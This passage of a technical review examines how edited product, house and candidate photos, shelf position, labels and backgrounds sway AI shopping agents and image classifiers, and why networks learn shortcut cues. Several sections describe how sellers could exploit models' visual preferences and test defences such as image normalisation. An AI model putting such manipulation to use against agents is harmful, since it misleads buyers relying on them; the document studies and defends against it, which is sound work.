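They did test the themes as a group, by giving the editor the whole list and asking for a single edit. For houses and hotels, this brought the choices closer to those for repeated editing. For products, it worked less well than simply asking for a more appealing photo, perhaps because a bed and a backpack need different settings. With new photos and a separate list for each product category, the score was 0.59, against 0.56 for the simple request, a difference that could be due to chance.

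### Patios, pools and power lines

Some of the edits changed more than the presentation. The editor had instructions to leave each house's structure alone, but the researchers' list of themes for houses includes patios, pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens, as well as new siding and garage doors. A house with a pool may well be the better choice, so a model that believes the photo and recommends that house is making a reasonable inference from false evidence.

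The same problem affects some of the products. Several edited photos show the product open, with cash and bank cards inside. A shopper can see how many cards a wallet holds from a photo of it open, but the editor had to invent any part of the inside that the original photo didn't show. One procedure also changed the materials of some products.

Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the "boundary between presentation and substance can be fuzzy". They define an item's identity as the underlying house, room, product or person, and allow changes to "minor amenities". To check that the items were still recognisable, they asked people to match 400 originals with their final versions. Both people who saw a pair got it wrong in only 11 cases, ten job candidates and one frying pan. However, someone could easily match a house to its original photo even if the editor had added a pool, so this test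 doesn't show that the edits left its value unchanged.

California law is stricter. Since January 2026, it has required estate agents to disclose digital changes to listing photos and provide the originals, as The Real Deal (2026) reported. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 723* (2025), the rule covers changes to landscaping, paving, facades and utility poles. It exempts adjustments such as lighting, colour and cropping if they don't change how the photo represents the property. Adding a patio or removing a power line would therefore require disclosure, but adding a sunset and lit windows is harder to classify.

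The objection is weaker for edits that only put a nicer kitchen behind a kettle. A cleaner experiment would restrict the editor to changes like this or score the two kinds of edit separately. Until then, the full shift of 0.2 to 0.4 is better evidence that edited photos influence agents than that backgrounds do.

### People preferred the edited photos too

The researchers also ran three experiments with a total of 154 people. In the first, 64 people each made 30 choices between original and edited photos. They chose the originals 29% to 30% of the time, depending on the editing procedure. The nine models' published scores average 28% to 30%. Those scores leave out inconsistent answers, which probably exaggerates the models' preferences, while the human figures include every answer. So people may have favored the edited photos at least as much as the models did.

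People chose the original photos of job candidates only 14% to 19% of the time, perhaps because the edits often replaced casual clothes with a suit. They chose the original photos of products 35% to 42% of the time, and with one of the three procedures, their preference for the edited versions could have been due to chance.

These results make it hard to argue that the models are malfunctioning just because they prefer edited photos. The preference may even be useful if an agent's job is to choose what its user would have chosen. But if its job is to find the better kettle, a beautiful kitchen in the photo is poor evidence, even if it sways people too. A popular agent could also repeat the same error across many purchases.

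How much harm this does depends on how else the items differ. When two kettles are equally good, choosing the one with the nicer photo doesn't harm the buyer. The experiment didn't measure which item was better, so it can't show how often an edit led a model to choose the worse one. For houses, the researchers could have checked whether the edits made the models more likely to choose the cheaper of two houses, but they don't report this.

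People and models did disagree about which edited photos were best. In the second human experiment, 50 people compared the final photos from the three procedures and had no clear favorite, choosing them 52%, 51% and 48% of the time. The 51% was for photos from an adaptation of a method called TextGrad, which the models chose only 13% to 31% of the time. The human experiment was too small to detect slight preferences, but it would probably have detected one as strong as the models'. This is better evidence that the models have preferences that people don't share, which a seller could exploit without making a photo more attractive to people.

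### Evening out the photos before choosing

One possible defence is *image normalisation*, which means editing both photos to remove irrelevant differences before the agent chooses. In Cherep and colleagues' version, a model looks for differences in features such as lighting, objects and background, and writes instructions for removing them without changing the item. An image editor applies the instructions, and the process can repeat.

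Three rounds of this brought the models' choices closer to 50% than one round did, but the models still favored the photos that had been through repeated editing. They also changed their answers more often when the photos were reordered. This is partly a sign of success, since position matters more when the photos are harder to tell apart, but it also means that some choices became arbitrary.

In the third human experiment, 40 people chose between photos after three rounds of normalisation. The regression gives the following shares for the originals, with choices from the first experiment as the comparison.

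| Task | Original chosen, no normalisation | Original chosen, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 34% | 50% |
| Hotels | 28% | 43% |
| Houses | 24% | 43% |
| Job candidates | 17% | 42% |

For people, then, normalisation removed the whole advantage of the edited product photos and most of the advantage in the other tasks.

But as well as restoring the edited photo, the method changes the original, sometimes by adding features from the edited one. The instructions for houses are to remove every difference in landscaping and features, so if one house really has a better garden, normalisation could hide it. An agent would then be fairer to sellers with poor photos but less useful to a buyer who wants a garden.

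### Separating the product from its position and label

Showing two photos in both orders is a simple way to control for position. This is harder when an agent chooses from a whole shelf and names its choice by a letter printed beside the product. If the agent chooses product A in the top left corner, that may be because of the product, the corner or the letter. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, November 2026) separated these three effects.

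They made images of shelves with 12 products each, and moved the products around so that each one appeared once in every position. The letters A to L ran in normal, reverse or random order. They then fitted a formula in which the probability of choosing option j is

P(j) = exp(α(letter) + γ(position) + δ(product)) / (sum of the same expression over all 12 options)

Here α, γ and δ are scores for the letter, the position and the product. Each product appears in many positions and with many letters, so the data can show which of the three is responsible for a choice.

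The main results come from Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, all newer than the models in *Visual Persuasion*. The letter A multiplied a product's odds of selection by 2.3 to 8.8, compared with an average letter. The top shelf multiplied them by 1.9 to 3.3 compared with the bottom shelf. For people choosing from shelf photos, the figure is about 1.1. When Kim and colleagues turned the image upside down, Claude and Qwen favored the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image, so they were evidently responding to position in the image rather than shelf height.

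Despite these effects, the models had fairly stable preferences for particular products. After a correction for noise, product scores from the normal view usually correlated above 0.9 with those from other camera angles, letters or wordings. This suggests that a model's choices can contain useful information about the products even when position and labels distort those choices.

The shelf study also avoids the objection about patios and pools. In one test, the researchers drew a yellow frame around a product and changed nothing else. The product's share of the choices rose by a factor of 4.4 to 5.8. The frame does not improve the product, though a shopper might take it for a sign of a special offer.

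The models resisted distractions better when they had a specific goal. If the request described a need that only one product met, such as checking for a fever, they chose that product 90% to 96% of the time. *Visual Persuasion* used much vaguer requests that asked only for a recommendation. An agent with detailed instructions might therefore be less sensitive to the photos, although neither study tested this with edited backgrounds.

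Kim and colleagues also added price tags. When asked to find the product with a given price, the models were right at least 99% of the time, but when they chose as ordinary shoppers, the price had no clear effect. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, a 1% increase in a product's price reduced its share of the choices by roughly 2.3% to 5.6%. The dollar value of a better photo would therefore depend heavily on the agent's instructions, and it would not be meaningful for an agent that ignores prices.

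### Photos inside a full listing

Real listings also contain text, which may reduce the influence of the photo. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of one item on copies of real web pages, including Amazon, eBay and Booking. Putting a bright colour behind the whole listing raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Blurring only the photo rarely reduced clicks, but blurring the whole listing, including its text, usually reduced them substantially.

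The four agents in that study seem to have relied mostly on the text, so the effects in *Visual Persuasion*, where the models had only the photo, may be larger than those on a real shopping site. However, a blurred photo of a laptop on a desk still shows both objects, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from moving the laptop to a nicer room.

The mock shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) would be a good place to test how a photo's background affects an agent's choices, because researchers can control every part of a listing. They could show the same kettle against two different backgrounds, keep the description fixed and vary the price. The price difference at which the agent picked each listing equally often would be the dollar value of one background over the other.

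## Object recognition with the background removed, replaced or mismatched

Researchers commonly test image classifiers on the same object against two backgrounds. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so they can measure a background's effect as a change in accuracy. Their methods would also work for price models with a few changes.

In an early study, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to recognise animals in photos from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained it on photos from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on new photos from those places and nine others. It was wrong 19% of the time at the familiar places and 41% at the new ones. Cropping the photos to the animal in both training and testing reduced these errors to 8% and 20%, but the error rate was still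 more than twice as high at the new places.

Each camera photographed a different mix of species, so a network could guess the animal partly by recognising the place, just as it could guess a car's price partly by recognising a dealer's showroom floor. Lighting and camera type also varied between places, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

### Nine classes on borrowed backgrounds

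Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, came closer to isolating the background's effect by cutting objects out of their photos with an algorithm called GrabCut and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class had 5,045 training photos and 450 test photos. For two of the background-only versions, they replaced the whole rectangle around the object with either black or repeated strips of the surrounding scene.

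The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, after training on ordinary photos. The last column is for a network trained on about four times as many photos. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Test photos | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 73.8% | 89.9% |
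| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from a fixed wrong class | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Background only, rectangle filled with scenery | 40.5% | 43.6% |
| Background only, rectangle painted black | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| Background only, object's outline painted black | 42.2% | 55.8% |

Xiao and colleagues' main measure is the gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds. For the network with more training data, it is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 percentage points. This slightly understates the cost of a mismatch, because about one in nine random backgrounds comes from the right class by chance. If r is the accuracy on the others, then

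75.6 = (1/9) × 89.9 + (8/9) × r

which gives r = 73.8. A mismatched background therefore reduced accuracy by about 16 points.

Across several network designs, the gap was 13 to 22 points after training on the larger nine-class set and 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet. The researchers couldn't fully explain the difference. In separate tests, training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photos hardly changed it.

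They also searched for the backgrounds that misled the network most. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. One insect background caused this error for about half of the non-insect objects, but most insect backgrounds caused it much less often.

The 87.5% figure counts an object as vulnerable if even one background in a large collection changes the model's answer. The test set has 3,600 photos from the eight other classes. If each of their backgrounds had an independent 0.1% chance of changing the answer, about 97% of objects would count as vulnerable. The figure is relevant to a seller who can try thousands of backgrounds on a pricing tool, but the 16-point loss is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary mismatch.

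### Why the gap is better than background-only accuracy

Background-only accuracy measures how well a network can guess from the background alone, not whether the background affects its answer when the object is visible. EfficientNet-B0, a small network trained on all of ImageNet, got only 11.9% of the background-only photos right, which is close to guessing, but its gap was also 11.9 points. ResNet-50 with the same training got 17.8% right, yet its gap was only 6.0 points.

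The filled rectangle in the background-only photos also reveals the object's size and proportions. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of this with a network trained on objects against black, which had no ordinary backgrounds to learn from. It classified about 23% of the background-only photos correctly.

Pasting also leaves rough edges around the cut-outs and may leave traces of their original backgrounds. Comparing the random-class photos with the originals would have shown a loss of 20.7 points, but 6.4 of those points were lost even with a background from the right class. The same-class and random-class photos went through the same processing, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes much of the effect of that processing.

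The gap disappeared for a network trained on random-class backgrounds, which carry no information about the object. It classified 71.3% of photos with same-class backgrounds correctly and 71.5% of those with random-class backgrounds.

The gap measures how much a network's answers depend on the background, whatever the cause. It doesn't prove that the network learned to associate whole backgrounds with classes. The published results imply a gap of almost 12 points even for the network trained on objects against a black background. Slivers of scenery around the training cut-outs might explain this, or some backgrounds may look like parts of animals.

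### What a white patch gives away

A simpler method is to paint over part of the photo. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks this way on 31,801 ImageNet photos. When they covered the object in white, accuracy ranged from 0.9% for one of the weakest networks to 5.9% for one of the strongest. Accuracy was low partly because the networks had to choose among 1,000 classes, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

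They also kept the object and replaced everything else. On VOC12, a smaller collection of photos, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% with a white background and to 46% with a texture. On Caltech101, it fell from 94% to 85% and 74%, respectively. The loss therefore depends heavily on what replaces the background. On ImageNet, stronger networks lost less accuracy when the background changed, even though they were better at guessing from the background alone.

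The researchers chose white to keep the patch's own influence small, but like the black rectangle, it can still reveal the object's size and proportions. It can also miss part of what it is meant to hide. In some photos of several ants, for example, not every ant was marked as an object, so the patch left at least one visible.

Sehwag and colleagues deal with such errors by comparing each network with a baseline network, assuming that the errors affect all networks. But a stronger network may be better at recognising the leftover ant, so some of its apparent skill with backgrounds could be ordinary object recognition.

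White poses another problem in a test of price prediction, because the model may already associate it with price. If white backgrounds go with expensive goods in the training data, replacing a kitchen table with white changes the price cue instead of removing it. A large white patch over the item could also make a cluttered snapshot look more like a studio photo.

### Mismatch by degrees

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, avoided the patch by using image-editing software to fill the space where the object had been. They inspected the results by hand and kept 1,137 backgrounds. Six representative networks still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, again choosing from 1,000 classes. Across all 35 models in the study, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

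The researchers then pasted objects onto 260 of these backgrounds to make 953,862 new images. Instead of sorting them into matched and mismatched, they measured how different the object's class was from the background's original class. A classifier has a list of weights for each class, which it uses to score how well a photo fits that class. For classes i and j with weight lists uᵢ and uⱼ, the distance is

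D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|)

which is small if the classifier looks for similar features in both. The researchers rescaled and averaged this distance over ten classifiers.

Accuracy fell steadily as the distance increased. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 farthest classes than for the 25 nearest, depending on the model, and 14.5 points lower on average. The drop was still 9.9 points after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out. In a separate sample, accounting for sharp changes in brightness and colour at the object's edge made almost no difference.

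On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance instead of falling, more often for scenes such as rooms and roads than for nature. Bersch and colleagues suggest that people expect a wider range of objects in places like rooms and roads, but they haven't tested this. Most second-hand goods are photographed in homes, so an average that includes forests and coral reefs may overstate how much an unusual background would matter for these goods.

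### Larger models and two misleading cues

In the 2020 experiments, networks that were more accurate on ordinary photos also tended to handle changed backgrounds better. Accuracy on ordinary photos is a less reliable guide to performance when two cues mislead the model at once. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match photos with short descriptions. In one test, the models had to distinguish city cars, such as compacts and sedans, from country cars, such as pickups and jeeps. Each car appeared against an urban or rural background, beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow.

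The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on the combination of car, background and object where it did worst. This score barely correlated with model size (0.05), although size correlated with accuracy on ImageNet (0.68). Three models with ImageNet accuracy of 83% to 85% had scores of 31%, 74% and 86%.

The training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 79%, compared with 54% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, though the two averages may not cover the same mix of model designs. A company building a price model on top of an existing vision model would benefit from testing several candidates on mismatched photos instead of just taking the largest.

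### Errors that large vision-language models really made

An object's surroundings can also mislead vision-language models that answer in text. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) found that 18 of these models did worse when objects appeared in unexpected scenes or were missing from expected ones. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the scene raised one model's accuracy at recognising objects from 62% to 71%, but another model did better with the scene left in.

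Unlike those tests, which start with a cue that the researchers suspected, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts with a model's mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o was then used to pick out the errors that probably came from a spurious cue, which left 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one typical case, a model answers that the weather is rainy because the image shows an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

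To check each explanation, the researchers had GPT-4o write two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the suspected cue and one without. An image generator made ten pictures from each description. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which the cue reduced accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models.

This is a good way to test a suspicion, but the threshold is fairly lenient. Suppose a cue has no effect and each model has a 50% chance of getting each picture right, independently of the others. One model would show a drop of 30 points or more about 13% of the time, and at least one of three would do so about 35% of the time. Real models are probably more consistent from picture to picture, so there should be fewer false cases than this, but some of the 124 may be mistakes.

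The researchers tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. On the 124 original questions, the best score was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. This score exaggerates the models' weakness because the questions were selected for being ones GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models are likely to share some of its errors. On the generated pictures with the cue, the best model scored 51.5%. The same models got 64% to 85% of ordinary questions right. About 70% of the cases in the collection involve objects that often appear together or one object that dominates the picture, rather than backgrounds.

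The prompt that tells a model to describe spurious features and then ignore them worked better here than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16% to 42%, and two smaller models reached 50% and 52%. This is some reason to try it on price prediction, though the models still got about half the questions wrong.

### Training on some cues and testing on others

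The researchers also trained two small models on some of the cases and tested them on others, so the cues in the test were new. Training on the generated pictures helped most.

| Training | Llama, new cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, new cues | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original misleading photos | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
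| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The researchers conclude that the models learned to avoid shortcuts in general, and that their lower scores on ordinary questions show how much they had depended on shortcuts. But Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that option B is the correct answer to more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions. A model could therefore improve on new cues by learning to choose B more often, which would also lower its scores on ordinary questions. This alone probably can't explain scores near 80%, but it could explain a good part of the improvement.

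Ye, Li and colleagues shuffled the options before running their own tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on 641 other questions lowered Qwen's score from 37.5% to 34.8%. They also split the work between two models. One sees the image but answers only simple factual questions about it, and the other works out the answer from those facts without seeing the image. After training the second model, this system scored 53.8%. Developers of a pricing tool could try the same approach by asking one model about a necklace's clasp, metal and any marks, and giving only those answers to the model that sets the price.

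### The same comparison with price bands

A price model needs only a few changes to the same-class and random-class test, with price bands in place of classes:

1. Choose several hundred items of one kind, such as handbags, from sellers who aren't in the training data. Sort them into five equal price bands and cut each item out of its photo.
2. Take a separate set of photos of the same kind of item. Remove the items, fill the gaps, inspect the results and label each background with the price band of the item it came from.
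3. Paste each cut-out onto several backgrounds from its own band and several from randomly chosen bands. Use the same method, size and position for both.
4. Run the model on all the photos. Subtract the share of correct bands on random-band backgrounds from the share on same-band backgrounds.
5. Keep the predicted prices as well, and calculate the swap ratio between backgrounds from the top and bottom bands.

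With K bands, a random background has a 1 in K chance of coming from the right band. Multiplying the gap by K/(K − 1) corrects for this, giving the difference between matched and mismatched backgrounds. The correction raises the gap by only an eighth for nine classes, but by a quarter for five bands.

The hypothetical market shows why the fifth step is necessary. It has two price bands, $200 and $100. The model that combines appearance and background always predicts more than $150 on white backgrounds and less than $150 on others, so its predicted band depends only on the background. It is right for 90% of items on same-band backgrounds and 50% on random-band ones, a gap of 40 points. The background-only model has the same gap, although its swap ratio is higher (1.73 instead of 1.58). The appearance-only model is right for 80% of items on both kinds of background, so it has no gap.

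If every seller switches to a white background, the gap falls to zero even though the model depends on the background as much as before. A developer who expects photo styles to change should therefore include backgrounds that are rare today.

A small test can easily miss a moderate effect. With 500 items, one background of each type per item and an accuracy of about 75%, a gap of five points could be due to chance. Using several backgrounds per item helps, and so does using many different backgrounds overall, since results from a few rooms might reflect peculiarities of those rooms. Because price bands are ordered, the developer can also check whether the predicted price rises steadily with the background's price band, which uses more of the data than counting right and wrong answers.

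## Why networks prefer easy cues: experiments with two competing features

One of Xiao and colleagues' classifiers lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy when the background didn't match the object, even though the object was in plain view. This happened partly because backgrounds were informative in the training photos. To find out what else matters, researchers have built artificial datasets in which they control how informative and how easy to read each cue is.

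### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

Each artificial example belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and has two hidden numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. A feature's predictivity is how often the sign of its number gives the correct class, and it rises with μ. A μ of 1.04 gives a predictivity of 85%, and a μ of 1.28 gives 90%.

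The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The amplitudes α_s and α_c control availability. Making α_s 64 times as large as α_c makes the shortcut much more prominent in the input, but no better as a guide to the class.

Both features carry information, so a network that uses the shortcut isn't necessarily making a mistake. The researchers therefore compare it with the best possible classifier. They run both on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, including many where the two features disagree. Their measure is equivalent to

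reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|

shortcut bias = the network's reliance − the best classifier's reliance

where a_s is the share of grid points at which the answer matches the sign of the shortcut, and a_c is the same for the core feature. A classifier that used only the shortcut would match it every time and match the core feature half the time, for a reliance of 1. One that used only the core feature would have a reliance of −1.

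The comparison matters because it isn't obvious how much the best classifier relies on each feature. Random variation in the two features has a correlation of 0.6, so the shortcut partly repeats the core feature's errors. When the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. A shortcut with a predictivity of 78% would add nothing to the core feature, even though it is right far more often than chance.

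### When availability wins

The core feature always had a predictivity of 90%. When the shortcut was equally predictive but had a larger amplitude, networks preferred the shortcut. When its amplitude was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. One example network from Hermann and colleagues had a bias of 0.53.

Deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong. Linear networks, which output a weighted sum of their inputs however many layers they have, were nearly unbiased. Adding one hidden layer of either ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, or tanh units, which flatten large values, was enough to create a bias.

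A feature's availability also depends on how much processing a network needs to recover it. In another experiment, both features had the same amplitude, but the researchers passed the core feature through extra random layers before the network received it. The networks relied more on the other feature, which needed less processing. By analogy, a network can detect a white wall almost directly from the pixel values, but it needs many steps to judge the quality of a bag's stitching.

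The researchers then turned the two hidden numbers into pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's colour depended on the shortcut, and the square's colour depended on the core feature. The circle's area ranged from 400 pixels, under 1% of the picture, to 2,000 pixels. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle when the circle was larger. When the circle was four times its original size, the network was biased towards it even when the square was more predictive.

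This could help explain why backgrounds have so much influence, since a necklace may fill a twentieth of a photo while the wall behind it fills half. But the circle and square were equally simple, and a background usually differs from an item in more than size, so the experiment isolates only one of several possible reasons.

The last test used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto land or water scenes. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the scene matched the bird. As the match became more reliable, accuracy on birds in the wrong scene fell sharply, much more than it would have for the best classifier. The networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed parts of the background, made the background grey or added noise to the background. Enlarging the bird also makes it easier to recognise, so that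 change doesn't isolate the effect of the background, but the other changes didn't alter the bird.

These effects also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained. Several price models are trained this way, including the transfer models for bicycles and the Cambridge house classifier. Freezing the earlier layers therefore doesn't rule out a preference for the background.

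### A price model with ten pixels

A small example shows the effect of size. Suppose a photo has ten pixels, nine showing the background and one showing the item. Half the items cost $200 and half cost $100. Every pixel is +1 in a photo of a $200 item and −1 in a photo of a $100 item, so the background and the item give the same information. The model is linear, with one weight for each pixel, and an output of +1 means $200 and −1 means $100.

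Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts here with every weight at zero. At each step, it changes a pixel's weight in proportion to the pixel's value times the model's error, averaged over the photos. All ten pixels have the same values, so their weights stay equal. Training stops when each weight reaches 0.1, because the output is then exactly right. The background contributes nine tenths of the prediction only because it makes up nine of the ten pixels.

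Treating the nine background pixels as one feature gives the same answer. Nine identical pixels act like a single one with an amplitude of √9 = 3. If z is +1 or −1, the model receives 3z from the background and z from the item, and gradient descent gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.1:

output = 0.3 × 3z + 0.1 × z = 0.9z + 0.1z

For a background of amplitude a and an item of amplitude b, the background's share is a²/(a² + b²).

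If a $200 item appears in front of a $100 item's background, the model outputs −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, or $110. Changing only the background moves the predicted price 90% of the way from $200 to $100, even though the model prices every ordinary photo perfectly.

Other weights fit the data equally well. A model could price every photo perfectly using only the item, with a weight of 1, or only the background, with a weight of 1/3. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the perfect solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 0.1 here, compared with 0.11 for the background alone and 1 for the item alone. It therefore favours prominent cues, which need only small weights.

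### When the two cues disagree

The linear model relies on the background only because the two cues are perfectly redundant. Suppose the background matches the price for 90% of items, as in the hypothetical market, while the item always matches the price. Then only one set of weights prices every photo perfectly, and it gives the background a weight of zero. Gradient descent will eventually reach these weights, whatever the cues' amplitudes, because the model can compensate for a weak cue by giving it a larger weight.

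Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly unbiased. This is because their two features contained separate random variation, so there was a single best way to combine them. A network that trains long enough can find that combination even if one feature is much stronger.

However, "long enough" can be a long time. The table shows how much swapping the background changes the predicted price at different points in training. One unit of time is how long gradient descent takes to learn 99% of the combination of features it learns fastest, which is mostly background.

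| Training time | Change in price from swapping the background |
|---|---|
| 1 | $65 |
| 5 | $35 |
| 10 | $16 |
| 29 | under $1 |

If a developer stopped training at time 5, the model would still depend heavily on the background, although longer training would have removed nearly all of that dependence.

Penalizing large weights also keeps the background in use. Developers often add such a penalty to the error to help prevent a model from fitting noise. In this example, if 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights is added to the mean squared error, a swap still changes the price by $17 after training has finished. With a penalty ten times as large, the change is $51. Minimizing this total allows some pricing error in exchange for smaller weights, and the background needs a smaller weight than the item to change the price by the same amount.

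*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a general version of both results for targets that can be any number, such as prices. Its measure, which resembles a background swap, replaces the core part of an example with an unrelated one, keeps the spurious part, and calculates the covariance between the model's output and the original target. For linear regression without a penalty, this covariance is zero on average when there are enough data to determine a single solution, but it is generally nonzero with a penalty.

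The same paper offers a possible explanation for the effect of a hidden layer. It proves that a very wide network whose first layer is random and fixed makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty, even if the network is trained without one. This implicit penalty is larger for more strongly curved activation functions and smaller when there are more training examples per input. In an experiment with no explicit penalty, the spurious correlation remained with tanh units but almost disappeared with a nearly linear activation function. Hermann and colleagues trained all the layers of their networks, so the theorem doesn't apply to them exactly, but the two results are consistent.

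The researchers also measured how simple a background is by how much of its variation lies in a few directions. If many background pixels become lighter or darker together, a few directions account for most of the variation, as when a studio wall is white in some photos and grey in others. In photos of boats and trucks, the models relied less on the background after the researchers spread its variation more evenly across directions.

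### Why some directions are learned first

The times in the table follow from the *kernel account* of training. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on example x′ changes the network's output for example x. For an extremely wide network, the kernel barely changes during training. With squared error, the training then splits into separate directions, which are patterns of output across the training examples. The error that remains in direction i after time t is

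error(t) = error(0) × e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the direction's *eigenvalue*, a number that describes how strongly the kernel responds to it. Directions with larger eigenvalues lose their errors faster. In the ten-pixel example with 90% agreement, the two eigenvalues are about 9.66 and 0.34. The first direction is mostly background, and the network learns it about 29 times as fast.

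Hermann and colleagues use this account to derive how predictivity and availability interact. For two features with amplitudes a₁ and a₂ and class centres μ₁ and μ₂, a wide ReLU network is more sensitive to the one with the larger product aμ. By this rule, a shortcut with 85% predictivity would need only 1.24 times the amplitude of a core feature with 90% predictivity to have more influence.

The proof assumes one hidden layer, very little variation within each class and an approximate form of the ReLU kernel. It measures the effect of slightly changing a feature's amplitude, and the two features' effects first differ at the ninth derivative. So the theorem is better evidence of which feature the network favours than of how strongly it favours it.

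By a companion theorem, the measured preference for available features is zero in linear networks, regardless of the weights. This is because a linear network has only one function to learn in this setting, and changing an amplitude changes the function's size but not its shape. The theorem is compatible with the ten-pixel example, because with amplitudes of 3 and 1 that function still takes nine tenths of its output from the background. The experiments with noisy features are more informative about linear models than this theorem.

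Shortcuts can also have large eigenvalues because they are common. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses a linear network trained with squared error on clustered examples. Clusters where the shortcut matches the label contain most of the examples, so they produce larger eigenvalues and the network learns them first.

They also calculate the weights at the end of training. If the clusters' centres are at right angles and have length 1, a cluster that makes up a share π of the data receives a weight of

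π / (v + π)

where v is the variance within the clusters. With v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09, a ratio of about five. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Common cases therefore have much more influence on the finished model when the examples vary a lot, as photos do.

Lim and colleagues call this a lasting preference for shortcuts, while Hermann and colleagues call linear networks nearly unbiased. They disagree mostly about what "bias" means. The formula gives the weights of the best linear model for the training data, and Hermann and colleagues count only reliance on the shortcut beyond that model's. By their definition, a model can give most of its weight to a shortcut and still be unbiased, but it may make large errors after sellers change their photos.

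Lim and colleagues also examined nonlinear networks. In Waterbirds, the directions with large eigenvalues mainly depended on the background. In photos of digits with a coloured patch in the corner, a larger patch matched the top directions more closely, as the larger circle did in the earlier experiment. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, for a kernel model, that networks initially learn a strong and frequent spurious feature faster than the core one.

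The order in which a network learns features depends partly on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies deep linear networks with squared error. With ordinary gradient descent, these networks learn their components one after another. With an idealised version of Muon, a newer training method, they lose this order and learn rare and common patterns more evenly. This could help a model recognise expensive items on cluttered backgrounds, but the paper also cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

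### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Before Hermann and colleagues' experiments, researchers had described the same preference as *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces needed to draw the best boundary between two classes. For example, one brightness threshold might separate white backdrops from other backgrounds, while telling a real designer bag from a copy would need a much more complicated boundary.

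In one test, each picture has a handwritten digit above a small photo. One class combines a 0 with a car, and the other combines a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. Networks trained on 50,000 of these pictures used only the digit. Shuffling the photos among the test pictures left accuracy unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

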